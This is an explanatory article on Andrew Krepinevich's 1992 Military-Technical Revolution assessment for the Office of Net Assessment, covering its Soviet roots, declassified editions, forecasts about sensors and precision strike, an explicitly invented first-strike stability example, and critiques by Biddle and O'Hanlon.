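# Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 Military-Technical Revolution assessment and CSBA's later work on AI in warfare

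## The Pentagon office and the Soviet ideas behind the 1992 assessment

*The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment* is a study of future warfare that Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr., then a US Army lieutenant colonel, wrote for the Pentagon in July 1992. A military-technical revolution (MTR) is a fundamental change in warfare that occurs when new technology, weapon systems, operational concepts (plans for how forces will fight with their equipment) and organization combine. Krepinevich argued that such a revolution had begun, driven by sensors, precision weapons and information networks, and that only militaries willing to change their concepts and organization would benefit fully.

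### The office, its director and CSBA

Krepinevich worked in the Office of Net Assessment, which the Nixon administration set up inside the Pentagon in 1973. A net assessment is a long-range comparison of rival militaries meant to show where a competition is heading, and until the early 1990s the rival was nearly always the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall directed the office from its founding until January 2015. It was never large. Krepinevich's April 2025 essay *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* put it at a dozen or so staff with a research budget of roughly $20 million. Much of its output was secret, and some of it reached only one or two readers, according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025).

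Krepinevich served there as Marshall's military assistant. He later directed the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute funded by grants, donations and government contracts, which republished the study in 2002. That edition, *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), is the main source on how the study came about, because it includes a foreword by Marshall and an introduction by Krepinevich. Neither man was neutral about the study. In describing itself on the opening pages, CSBA took for granted that a military revolution was emerging and that the US military had to transform in response. Marshall, who wrote in the foreword that the study had "held up well over time", was the official who had commissioned it.

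### What Soviet officers saw in American weapons

The idea of an MTR was Soviet. Marshall recalled that in the mid-to-late 1970s his office noticed Soviet officers writing as if a period of major change in warfare had begun. Although the United States was building the new weapons, Soviet theorists were the ones working out what they would lead to.

They had a practical reason to look closely, which Dima Adamsky, a scholar of strategic studies, traces in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* to a problem in Soviet war plans of the 1960s. Troops had to spread out to survive a nuclear strike, but they also had to mass to break through NATO's line. The Soviets therefore planned to attack in echelons, or successive waves, with the later waves waiting far to the rear. The first wave would open gaps in the line. The plan depended on the later waves arriving to pour through those gaps, which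 would bring them so close to NATO's troops that NATO could not use tactical nuclear weapons.

American projects of the 1970s threatened to stop Soviet tank columns before they reached the front. Assault Breaker, a Defense Department project tested late in the decade, paired airborne radar with missiles that would scatter guided submunitions over tanks well behind the front. The US Army adopted the same aim in its AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982, and NATO did so in a plan called Follow-on Forces Attack. None of this required nuclear weapons. Soviet analysts calculated that precision strikes were nearly as effective as tactical nuclear strikes if the targets were detected in time. By the early 1980s, Warsaw Pact defense ministers considered the new conventional weapons more ominous than the arrival of nuclear weapons had been. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from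 1977, worried that Western technology could cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

Fear of particular American projects only partly explains the theory. Adamsky finds that the discussion began around the mid-1970s, before the Western doctrines took shape, as an inquiry into how scientific progress would change war. Soviet forecasters counted two earlier revolutions in the twentieth century, the first brought by mechanized ground and air warfare and the second by nuclear weapons and missiles. Microelectronics, lasers and precision guidance looked to them like the start of a third. Ogarkov insisted that the ability to see and strike deep was a break with the past and would require new kinds of operations and new force structures, not just adjustments to the old ones.

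Adamsky argues that Soviet officers saw this first, even though their country was less advanced, because it fit their existing military thought. Soviet military science trained them to look for such breaks, and in the 1930s Marshal Tukhachevsky had developed a theory of "deep operations", attacks through the full depth of an enemy's defenses. Precision weapons provided a new way to carry out such attacks. Most Western commanders saw AirLand Battle only as a better way to hit the second wave on the Central Front in Europe.

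The theory centered on the reconnaissance-strike complex, the Soviet term for a network of sensors, command systems and long-range precision weapons. Targets were becoming more mobile and harder to distinguish from decoys, so a force that found one had only a short time to hit it. Separate organizations for finding targets, deciding what to strike and shooting would waste that time. Soviet theorists therefore wanted reconnaissance on the ground, in the air and in space to feed an automated command system, which would direct missiles and aircraft to targets before they moved.

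In Krepinevich's summary, Soviet theorists expected front lines and rear areas to blur until a country contained only "targets" and "non-targets". Warning time would shrink, and a defender who waited for the attack might already have lost, so defense could come to mean striking first. A second stage would bring lasers, particle beams and robotics. Krepinevich found these ideas thought-provoking, but wrote that Americans still had to decide how many of the Russian premises to accept.

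The Soviets and the Americans each credited the other side with inventing the reconnaissance-strike complex. Soviet journals from 1983 attributed it to the US military, and the Soviet military dictionary defined it as a "foreign term". American specialists, Adamsky notes, called it a purely Soviet innovation with no Western counterpart. Some of them also thought that Soviet observers had read far too much into the Assault Breaker tests. Marshall's office later concluded that the Russians were right, but this was not independent confirmation, because the Soviet theory rested partly on American programs, seen at their most promising. Marshall also recalled that his office favored more investment in such systems precisely because they worried Moscow.

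The Soviet Union tested parts of the theory in exercises from 1980 onward, including the Zapad maneuvers of 1981 and 1983, but never put it into practice. Ogarkov quarreled with Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov over Afghanistan, procurement and much else, and lost his post in September 1984. Around then, he conceded in print that there were too few of the new weapons. Under Gorbachev, the country lacked the money and political will to carry out the theory. In Afghanistan, Soviet troops linked reconnaissance, command and fire in only a few local operations. By 1990 the Soviet Union could not build the force its theory required, and Marshall wanted to know whether the United States, which had much of the equipment, should adopt the theory.

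### How the assessment came about

In the mid-1980s, Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf chaired a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy. Asked to look twenty years ahead, the group named a major change in warfare as one of three likely changes for planners to watch.

The assessment grew out of several conversations. On December 19, 1990, while US forces were assembling in the Persian Gulf, Marshall held a meeting on how to study the security environment after the war. He wanted to get away from Cold War balance studies, although the Soviet Union still existed. Two days later he asked Krepinevich to think about how military competition might change. They met again on January 24, 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed whether they were watching a real break in military operations and how they would recognize a new "blitzkrieg". Marshall observed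 that such transformations had usually surprised military organizations.

The assessment formally began on August 1, 1991, when Marshall met with a small group of advisers. He was not sure such an assessment was possible, but the advisers thought the question was too important to ignore. Krepinevich got the job of leading the work and writing it up.

Krepinevich's approach was unusual for the office. A typical assessment drew on one person or a small group, but he used many panels of experts from inside and outside the Defense Department, partly because Marshall hoped that they would come away with a shared vocabulary for discussing change in warfare. He also relied very little on classified information. Comparing existing forces requires secret data about weapons and readiness, whereas Krepinevich was speculating about technologies and concepts that mostly did not exist yet, with military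 history as his main evidence. The original still went out as a classified document, but nearly every paragraph is marked "U" for unclassified.

The panels produced what Marshall called a consensus that a revolution was under way. In a July 1992 covering memo to the Secretary of Defense, which survives with the Office of Net Assessment's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), he described the agreement as surprising and said Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, had played a major role in creating it. This consensus is thin support for a forecast spanning decades, because the panelists were invited experts meeting soon after a lopsided victory, in a process that Marshall had designed partly to get people speaking the same language. He wrote that the conclusions were "somewhat tentative" and that the working groups had probably missed some relevant thinking. For instance, he had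 only recently learned that the Navy had set up a new doctrine command.

Marshall advised that the Pentagon's first task for the next couple of years was to shrink the forces without wrecking them. Experiments with new concepts could follow once budgets had settled, and he did not ask for a crash program. He urged the Secretary to read the last section, on how to manage innovation, and asked for a meeting about it.

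The study circulated that month to generally favorable reviews, which surprised Krepinevich and Marshall because the study strongly implied that the armed services would have to reform themselves. A fuller second assessment followed in July 1993. Around this time, the office replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), because some readers were treating the revolution as mainly or entirely a matter of technology, the error the study had warned against. Both phrases come from Soviet military writing. Krepinevich later preferred "military revolution", which was closer to historians' usage and had no Soviet associations.

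By 2002 Krepinevich credited the two assessments with significantly influencing American strategic debate and prompting calls for a "transformation" of the military. CSBA published his 1992 text on October 2, 2002.

### The declassified original and the 2002 edition

The Pentagon released an earlier public version of the assessment in February 1997, with passages removed. Robert Wampler of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in November 1995. Marshall decided what to remove, on the grounds that some passages concerned military plans and vulnerabilities and others contained internal advice. Five years later, CSBA published a version with text in the places where Marshall had removed it.

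One of the passages missing from the 1997 release was a paragraph on the limits of American sensors. According to the CSBA text, decoys and maneuver could defeat these sensors, radar aircraft could not see as deep into enemy territory as commanders wanted without being put at risk, and the Gulf War had shown how hard it was to target mobile Scud missiles. Without this paragraph, the release gave a more favorable picture of the technology than Krepinevich had.

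Marshall also removed the names of states that might compete with the United States. The CSBA edition names Germany, Japan and the European Union as able to compete immediately, and France, Russia and China as states that might catch up within twenty years. Its longer list of possible later competitors includes Britain, India and Israel. Several of those named were close allies, which presumably made the list awkward. But the covering memo, published in the same release, still included the sentence "The most capable potential competitors are our allies", so removing the names hid less than it might seem.

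The largest cuts were in the closing chapter. The Office of Net Assessment release omits the whole discussion of how to identify useful innovations and the whole discussion of allies, in which Krepinevich asked whether Washington should share its new capabilities, lend them out to build dependence, or keep them to itself. It also omits a passage suggesting that the United States might actively discourage the rise of a first-rate technological rival. But the 1997 release includes Marshall's memos, which CSBA left out.

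Where both versions print the same passage, they match except for minor differences, and even share the repeated misspelling "blitzkreig". This means that CSBA did not quietly improve the forecasts in those passages with ten years of hindsight. The restored passages are less certain, because they are blank in the 1997 release and can't be compared. For example, the phrase "European Union" is slightly early for July 1992. The treaty creating the Union dates from that February, but the Union came into being only in November 1993.

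### The office since 2025

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo "disestablishing" Marshall's office. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment* that he had ordered managers to reassign all its employees and cancel related contracts. James Baker, who had succeeded Marshall in 2015, ceased to be director that day. The Pentagon said the staff would move to "mission-critical roles" but, as The New York Times noted, did not specify them. The Pentagon's statement, reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2025), also mentioned a plan to rebuild the office. Krepinevich protested in his April 2025 essay that the office cost very little and had repeatedly changed American strategic thinking, citing its early warnings about China.

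The closure lasted about seven months. On October 24, 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. It came back with a smaller budget. Its standing in 2026 is less clear. The Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), a register dated June 24, lists Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The register covers senior posts rather than offices, so the office may still exist under a lower-ranking head.

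## How sensors, precision weapons and networks were expected to change war

Krepinevich defines a military-technical revolution by four elements: technology, military systems, operational concepts and organization. Together they must "alter fundamentally the character and conduct of military operations". In the tank warfare of 1940, roughly speaking, the technology was the combustion engine and the radio, and the military system was the tank. The operational concept was to break through at one point and drive deep into the enemy's rear, and the organization was the panzer division, which kept the tanks together.

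A military-technical revolution is defined by the size of the change, which eventually makes the old ways of measuring military strength useless. It does not have to happen quickly. The change from the trenches of the First World War to the mobile warfare of the Second took a generation, and nuclear weapons and doctrine took ten to fifteen years to emerge.

### France, Germany and Britain between the wars

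France lost in six weeks in 1940 even though it had most of the technology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), the French had 3,254 tanks on the northeastern front against 2,439 German ones, and their best models were superior. But the French put only a third of their tanks in armored divisions and spread the rest around the army to support infantry, while the Germans put theirs into ten panzer divisions. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle" that senior headquarters controlled tightly, whereas German doctrine encouraged junior commanders to act on their own. French air commanders were slow to answer requests for support, and their fighter units managed only 0.9 sorties a day, compared with 4.0 for German units.

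Krepinevich concluded that the French had prepared to use their aircraft, tanks and radios to refight the First World War more effectively, an example of how new equipment brings only marginal gains when the doctrine stays the same.

The equipment was less equal than he implied. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, whose findings appear in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design*, shows that the French were poorly supplied with radios, while the Germans had deliberately fitted them to their tanks. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Germany's new form of war* that the Germans largely applied classical principles of warfare and took an astonishing risk by committing their whole air force to the first assault. If Tooze is right, the German concept was less novel than the 1992 assessment requires. Even so, France lost despite having more and better tanks.

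The British case is better evidence on organization. British strategists such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart were the first to describe the ideas behind blitzkrieg, and Britain led in mechanized warfare in 1918, yet its army never reorganized to fight that way. At sea, the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on the Royal Navy's carriers, which slowed the development of carrier warfare. American naval officers judged a carrier by how many sorties it could launch, while the British cared more about detecting threats to their battleships.

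Krepinevich admitted that organization was not the only difference. Britain hoped to avoid another land war on the Continent, an option Germany did not have. The Treaty of Versailles had also stripped Germany of tanks and planes, so its officers had no old equipment to argue for keeping. American carriers had to cross the Pacific, while the British thought of their island as a huge aircraft carrier. These differences make it hard to say how much reorganization alone would have achieved.

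Innovation also does not guarantee an advantage, because a revolution can change how all sides fight without favoring any of them. The United States and Japan both developed carrier aviation, and neither dominated the sea as Germany dominated on land from 1939 to 1942. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to adapt to rifled weapons and railroads, and neither gained much of an advantage over the other.

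Krepinevich thought the United States in 1992 was in a position like that of the early 1920s. He compared the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai, an early massed tank attack late in the First World War that gave a glimpse of what tanks could do. US forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems in the Gulf, and even then achieved only a fraction of what he thought possible. No event had yet proved the new revolution as clearly as the fall of France had proved the last one.

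### From finding a target to destroying it

Krepinevich expected the new form of war to grow out of three technologies.

The first was the ability to gather, process and pass on information about targets quickly. In peacetime, a military would use it to build what Krepinevich called a functional profile of a possible enemy. The profile would list the targets that supported a function, such as communications or electric power, and estimate how many an attacker had to destroy to stop that function for the length of the war. Planners would use such profiles to identify the enemy's "center of gravity", the set of targets whose loss would leave it unable or unwilling to resist.

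The second technology was the precision-guided munition, a bomb or missile that steers itself or is steered to its target. These had appeared in the Vietnam War and were the most mature of the three. With longer ranges, they could reach targets across a whole theater of war.

Simulation was the third, and Krepinevich gave it a surprisingly large role. Large joint forces rarely have the time or space to practice together, but they can rehearse on linked computers. Simulations could also weed out poor ideas before anyone paid for a field exercise. He even imagined "test strikes", in which an attacker would hit a few targets of one kind, compare the damage with the simulation's prediction, and then either attack the rest or try another kind. He was thinking of the bombing of Germany, where the Americans tried several types of target before finding a weak point, and of North Vietnam, where they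 attacked transport, oil and electricity without getting the result they wanted. He also warned that people can rig simulations, and have done so.

Krepinevich expected a revolution in warfare only when the networks that find targets and assess damage were connected to the weapons, forming the reconnaissance-strike complex that Soviet theorists had described. Like them, he saw time as the critical variable.

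A force connected in this way could open an information gap by knowing more about its enemy than the enemy knew about it. Krepinevich called the goal information dominance, which meant holding this advantage while denying the enemy the means to catch up. The force would first attack the enemy's satellites, sensors and communications. Each success would leave the enemy less able to see the battlefield and defend itself, so drones and radar aircraft could safely fly closer and find more targets.

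The attacker could then strike at the center of gravity almost at once. In older campaigns, an army had to beat the enemy's forces one battle at a time before it could threaten what they protected. Krepinevich thought near-simultaneous strikes might cripple a state before most of its troops had been defeated, which might make an invasion unnecessary. If ground forces did have to invade, they would still rely mainly on long-range fire, with tanks and helicopters screening them as cavalry once did.

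Krepinevich thought these technologies would require a different kind of military. He suggested organizing forces by function, such as space control or forced entry, instead of by army, navy and air force. Junior commanders would directly receive information that headquarters had previously rationed. They would act quickly within a plan that senior commanders still controlled, so the organization would be partly flat and partly hierarchical. Businesses had found such changes hard, and he expected militaries to find them harder because controlling information was part of the hierarchy's power.

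### Hiders and finders

Krepinevich expected war to become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", with each side playing both roles, as targets became more likely to be destroyed once they were found. He therefore sorted equipment into "sunrise systems", which would gain value, and "sunset systems", which would lose it.

Krepinevich expected sunrise systems to be small, stealthy and mobile, even if that meant less armor. They would use electronic warfare and deception, fire at targets beyond the line of sight, and automate operations to save time. Much of their effectiveness would depend on the network, so their designs would need to accept new parts easily. Sunset systems would be hard to connect or upgrade, slow to move, easy to see, or dependent on large supply bases that an enemy could hit.

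| Sunset system | Why he expected it to decline | What he thought would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks and other heavy armor | Long-range fire avoids close combat, in which the enemy can recover lost information | Screening, holding ground, and fighting where there is no room to fall back, as on the Golan Heights |
| Crewed aircraft | Cruise missiles and drones linked to satellites could take over many strikes and much damage assessment | Stealth aircraft in the first strikes, with conventional aircraft following |
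| Large surface warships | They are easy to detect, and missiles and drones could replace many carrier missions | "Barges" carrying long-range missiles, some of them perhaps submerged |
| Large satellites | They are valuable and poorly protected | Smaller, stealthier and more numerous satellites, with quick replacement launches |

Krepinevich preferred a mix in which advanced units would open the way for ordinary ones, and he did not recommend scrapping the old equipment. The German army of 1940 was also mixed, and most of its divisions were not panzer divisions. The United States had no equal rival in 1992 and owned a large stock of weapons that were still better than those of its likely enemies. A wholly new force might also soon be obsolete.

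### Why equal rivals might strike first

Krepinevich expected peer competitors, his term for states able to exploit the new technologies fully or nearly so, to be anxious to attack each other first. Neither side starts with the information advantage that a strong military has over a much weaker one. Each relies on a network that the other can attack, and a damaged network may fail suddenly instead of gradually. The side that loses its network first may be unable to find targets, coordinate a reply or protect what is left.

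Nuclear strategists had already studied a similar problem. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and the enemy struck first. The same comparison applies to networks. Krepinevich gave no figures, and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that Blue and Red each have a network with a capacity of 100 points, and that a surprise attack at full strength destroys 80 of the other side's points. The victim retaliates with its remaining 20 points, a fifth of full strength, and so destroys 16. The attacker ends up with 84 points and the victim with 20, a lead of 64. Suppose also that war takes 70 points off each side's score, whoever wins, and that peace scores zero. The attacker then scores 64 − 70 = −6, and the victim scores −64 − 70 = −134.

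Neither side wants this war, because even a successful first strike is worse than peace. But suppose Blue believes Red is about to attack with probability *p*. Waiting has an expected score of −134*p*, while striking scores −6, so striking is better once *p* is above 6/134, or about 4.5 percent.

Now suppose both sides hide, harden and duplicate their networks, so that a full-strength first strike destroys only 30 points. The victim can reply at 70 percent of full strength.

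| Invented example | Fragile networks | Protected networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Points destroyed by the first strike | 80 | 30 |
| Points destroyed by the reply | 16 | 21 |
| Points left to attacker and victim | 84 and 20 | 79 and 70 |
| Score for striking first | −6 | −61 |
| Score for being struck first | −134 | −79 |
| Suspicion needed to justify striking | 4.5% | 77% |

With protected networks, Blue would have to be 77 percent sure of an attack before striking made sense. An assured second strike, the ability to hit back effectively after absorbing the first blow, weakens the incentive to strike first because it leaves an attacker with little to gain and makes waiting less dangerous.

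The fragile case is worse than the 4.5 percent figure suggests, because Red can do the same calculation. If Red knows that a slight suspicion would make Blue attack, Red has more reason to fear Blue, which in turn gives Blue more reason to fear Red. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such compounding fears could trap two rational players who understood their situation.

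Krepinevich thought that peers might end up with forces on a "hair-trigger", ready to fire on little warning and moving toward automated engagements. A side that stops to deliberate may lose its network in the meantime, and a calmer posture could tempt the other side to attack. But if a force fires whenever it sees a 5 percent chance of attack, and its estimates are accurate, it will start a war when no attack was coming in 95 of every 100 cases where it fires.

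Krepinevich expected peer competitors to put considerable effort into a second-strike capability, partly through missile and air defenses, but he did not work out what it would require. Such a capability is probably harder to assure without nuclear weapons. A few surviving nuclear missiles can destroy cities, whereas a conventional force needs enough working sensors and communications to find targets that have moved. He also doubted that a first strike would always be decisive, because the attacker might lack good information on its targets and a defender that kept enough of its network could still organize a defense.

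### Where the mechanism could fail

Decoys and mobile missiles could defeat American sensors, and weather, terrain and vegetation could interfere with them. The Gulf War had also revealed that the United States had not known about important Iraqi assets, including nuclear weapon facilities, so a functional profile of Iraq drawn up before the war would have been incomplete.

Damage assessment had improved little in decades. A commander who can't tell whether a target is destroyed must either waste weapons on it again or risk leaving it in use. Test strikes would also be of little use if nobody could measure their results.

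Commanders in the Gulf often received more information than they could use, much of it irrelevant. Meanwhile, some units were working from rough grids sketched on paper, even though tons of maps had reached the war zone. The military had usually responded to too much information by enlarging its staffs, which had not worked. Krepinevich saw the problem as a failure of organization, and new sensors would only have made it worse.

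Krepinevich also expected enemies to adapt. Iraq had neglected many simple countermeasures, and other states had watched the Gulf War. They could tunnel, hide, jam signals or seek nuclear weapons.

His most developed example was an imaginary "Streetfighter State", a hostile Third World country with Cold War weapons and a willingness to suffer heavy losses. It might have nuclear weapons, missiles and some precision munitions, but it would not seek information dominance and would be content if neither side had good information. Its forces would aim to deny the United States the use of space, air and sea without controlling them, for instance by detonating a nuclear weapon in the upper atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse would hurt the Americans more because they depended more on electronics.

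Such a state would start by avoiding a direct fight, using terrorism, subversion and insurgency at a level too low or ambiguous to provoke an American response. It would appeal to foreign publics and international bodies while it consolidated its gains. If the United States attacked anyway, it would put hostages around important targets and move its forces into cities or next to nuclear reactors and chemical plants. It might blow up some of these sites itself and blame the Americans. If US troops invaded, they would face guerrilla war and deliberate environmental destruction.

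This objection is more basic than decoys or bad weather, because the Americans might know exactly where a target was and be able to hit it, but still be unwilling to. Krepinevich called the scenario probably a worst case, since it assumed clever leaders, a committed population and good coordination amid chaos. He had not yet studied how far missile defenses, replacement satellites or covert operations might counter it.

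### The forecasts

Krepinevich hedged nearly all his predictions with "probably" or "may", but some were specific enough to check later. The boldest was that military capabilities might grow tenfold or more compared with similar forces of the previous ten to twenty years. CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* quotes a similar forecast made by Marshal Ogarkov in 1984, but that forecast concerned the destructive potential of conventional weapons. Krepinevich's claim was broader, and he did not specify how to measure it. This omission matters because he also held that the revolution would change the definition of military effectiveness.

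Krepinevich thought the transition could last another one or two decades, ending between about 2002 and 2012, though elsewhere he wrote of a change over "several decades". He expected the four sunset systems to become less central to military operations during the transition. He also expected commercial firms to develop more of the relevant technologies before the defense industry did, and the intervals between revolutions to shrink, perhaps until the revolutions overlapped.

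Krepinevich ranked potential rivals by their capabilities, not their intentions. The first group was Germany, Japan and the European Union. The second group, which might begin to compete significantly in about ten years, included China, India and Israel, and perhaps Britain, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. He listed France and Russia as possible members of both groups. States in the third group could not hope to compete technically within twenty years and would look for ways to frustrate those that could. Even so, he considered a Streetfighter State arguably the most formidable threat of the next ten to twenty years.

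### Four questions for the Pentagon

The assessment closes with four management issues for senior defense officials. Krepinevich found little evidence that the defense establishment was considering large-scale innovation.

Krepinevich thought the Pentagon first had to work out which innovations to pursue. Most American thinking had concerned large air and land campaigns, and he wanted a broader search over the next two to three years that included war at sea, in space and over information. The aim was to find more effective kinds of operation, not just to use new technology to do familiar ones better.

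Finding a good idea would not make the services adopt it. In the American cases Krepinevich reviewed, peacetime innovation had depended on senior officers who backed it and could protect and promote the younger officers working on it. Civilian leaders rarely forced such changes through because they did not stay in office long enough. The new operations would also involve more than one service, so no single service could manage the change. He suggested a larger role for the Joint Staff, which works across all of them.

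His third concern was how the Pentagon bought weapons. The acquisition process began with a careful statement of military requirements, but nobody could know them while the concepts were still changing. He wanted the Pentagon to buy moderate numbers of new systems from time to time so that units could experiment with them. Secret programs had shown that quicker development was possible in some cases, but he was "not at all certain" what the reform should be.

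The last issue was the role of allies. The United States had to decide whether to share its new capabilities. It also had to decide whether it wanted allies as capable as itself or allies that relied on it for certain functions, and this choice might vary by type of mission. Allies might be unable to afford the new systems, which would settle part of the question. The United States could also become dependent on other countries. If American weapons used foreign components, a supplier country could hold up a US operation, a position Krepinevich compared to Britain's in the Suez Crisis of 1956.

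## What critics and later wars say about the predicted revolution

Within about five years of Krepinevich's assessment, the revolution in military affairs was official Pentagon policy. Most of the evidence for it still came from the Gulf War, which critics soon argued Pentagon planners had misread.

### From the assessment to "transformation"

Krepinevich (1994) made the argument public in *Cavalry to Computer*, an article in The National Interest. He counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and kept the four elements of the 1992 definition, calling each necessary but not sufficient. The English longbow could pierce a knight's armor, for example, but English armies also had to learn to combine archers with dismounted men-at-arms. He denied that the Gulf War had itself been a revolution. US forces had shown no dramatic new doctrine or organization, and they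 had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as in the Linebacker air operations of 1972 in Southeast Asia.

Others were much less cautious than the 1992 assessment, which had discussed decoys and overloaded headquarters. According to CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that by about 2015 American commanders could have near-perfect information on everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles square, enough to cover North Korea.

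In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka introduced network-centric warfare, the idea that military power comes more from the links between units than from the units themselves. Units that share the same picture of the battle could coordinate without waiting for orders. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes the concept as being about "human and organisational behaviour" and not narrowly about technology. The concept thus kept the 1992 assessment's stress on organization, but it gave less weight to an enemy who adapts. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps complained that Cebrowski and Garstka promised total dominance and supported the promise with business studies. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, later recounted that Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College had asked how well the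 concept would work against an opponent of nearly equal strength.

Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary from 2001, called his program "transformation", and Cebrowski became director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. In the foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski described networking as a vital part of the program. Official documents still mentioned concepts and organization, but the services had not changed either very much. Tomes (2004), in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that rhetoric had outpaced change throughout the 1990s. Budgets were falling, and few senior leaders wanted to name programs that no longer fit, because Congress might cut them. The Foreign Affairs article *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* is harsher, describing network-centric warfare and transformation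 as new names for a change that Washington had demanded but failed to deliver since 1992.

### Biddle and the battle of 73 Easting

The Gulf War had persuaded many officials because it was so lopsided. A coalition of 795,000 troops lost only 240 to the enemy, fewer than one in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defense analyst Stephen Biddle disputed the usual explanation that advanced aircraft and bombs had broken the Iraqi army before the ground fighting began. He showed that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing and that at least 600 of them fought back. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

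Better American tanks did not explain the result either. The Marines mostly drove older M60A1s, which lacked the thermal sights and composite armor of the Army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, units playing the enemy in simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat American units in M1A1s.

Biddle's explanation was that new weapons make mistakes more deadly. Soldiers who disperse, use cover and combine infantry, tanks and artillery give even advanced weapons few good targets. The Iraqi Republican Guard did this badly. It piled sand around its vehicles instead of digging them in. The sand made the vehicles visible from thousands of meters away and did not stop American shells. The Guard's outposts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews were out of their vehicles, and some mistook the first explosions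 for another air raid and ran to the shelters.

He tested this explanation on the battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on February 26, 1991. An American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles there and lost one of its own to Iraqi fire. The Army, the Institute for Defense Analyses and a Pentagon research agency had reconstructed the battle minute by minute on a computer. Researchers could then rerun it with the Iraqis' mistakes corrected or American advantages removed.

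| Iraqi mistakes | American force | American vehicles lost, of about 68 |
|---|---|---:|
| Exposed positions and no warning, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Exposed positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Exposed positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
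| Exposed positions and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting both mistakes raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50 and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 meters farther than the Iraqis in the storm, but this advantage was useless because the Iraqi tanks stayed below ground level and rose to fire only when the Americans came close enough for the Iraqis to see them.

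Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis. In Biddle's account, technology matters a great deal because an army facing advanced weapons has to do nearly everything right. Technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little when both are skilled. He concluded that the Pentagon should not pay for new weapons by cutting training, and that it had less reason than reformers thought to abandon "sunset systems" such as tanks and carriers.

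The simulations are better evidence against the popular view of the Gulf War than against Krepinevich's forecast. In every run, American armor drove up to an Iraqi brigade and fought it. Nobody tested a reconnaissance-strike complex that could destroy the brigade from far away. In a later article, Biddle went beyond what this one battle could support and denied that there had been any revolution in conventional warfare since 1918, which would rule out the blitzkrieg as a revolution too. CSBA replied that he had restricted the claim to conventional war to avoid explaining nuclear weapons. This reply is weak because the 1992 forecast was also mainly about conventional forces.

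Biddle's second case was Afghanistan, where American special forces directed precision bombs for local allies on the ground in late 2001 and the Taliban collapsed quickly. In *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle (2002) used 45 interviews with participants, visits to the battlefields and written records to show that the campaign was "surprisingly orthodox". Bombs were crucial, but they worked together with ground troops who were at least as well trained and equipped as their opponents. In the summary reproduced by StrategyPage, he described al Qaeda fighters who reached point-blank range unseen at Highway 4 and Sayed Slim Kalay. Air power failed to find or destroy others at Bai Beche and in Operation Anaconda, and ground troops had to overrun them.

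Biddle agreed with Krepinevich that equipment alone does not win wars, but he thought that careful use of old methods would usually be enough.

### O'Hanlon on sensors, vehicles and computers

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution accepted, in a book Brookings published in 2000, that computers would keep improving quickly, but he thought enthusiasts were wrong to expect the same of sensors and vehicles.

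O'Hanlon's reasons were mostly physical. Computing power was doubling every 18 to 24 months as chips improved, but faster computers can't recover radiation that is blocked between the target and the sensor. Metal stops radiation, and no wavelength tends to penetrate more than 100 to 200 meters of water, so predictions of "transparent" oceans were unrealistic. Vehicles have to carry their own engines, fuel and armor, none of which was improving quickly. He saw nothing in these trends to support the idea that light vehicles moving at 200 kilometers an hour could replace heavy tanks.

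He rated 29 technologies by how much he expected them to change by 2020. He rated only computer hardware and software as revolutionary, meaning they would let forces do things they could not even attempt before. He expected high change in eight others and only moderate change in the remaining 19.

O'Hanlon (2018) graded these predictions in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* and found that he had been broadly right. Of the 29 ratings, 19 needed no change. He had been too optimistic about seven technologies, including chemical sensors and laser communications, and too pessimistic about robotics, missiles and radar. His grades are subjective, but the three technologies he underrated are important ones to get right in a test of this theory, because radar and missiles were the core of the reconnaissance-strike complex and robots were expected to come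 next.

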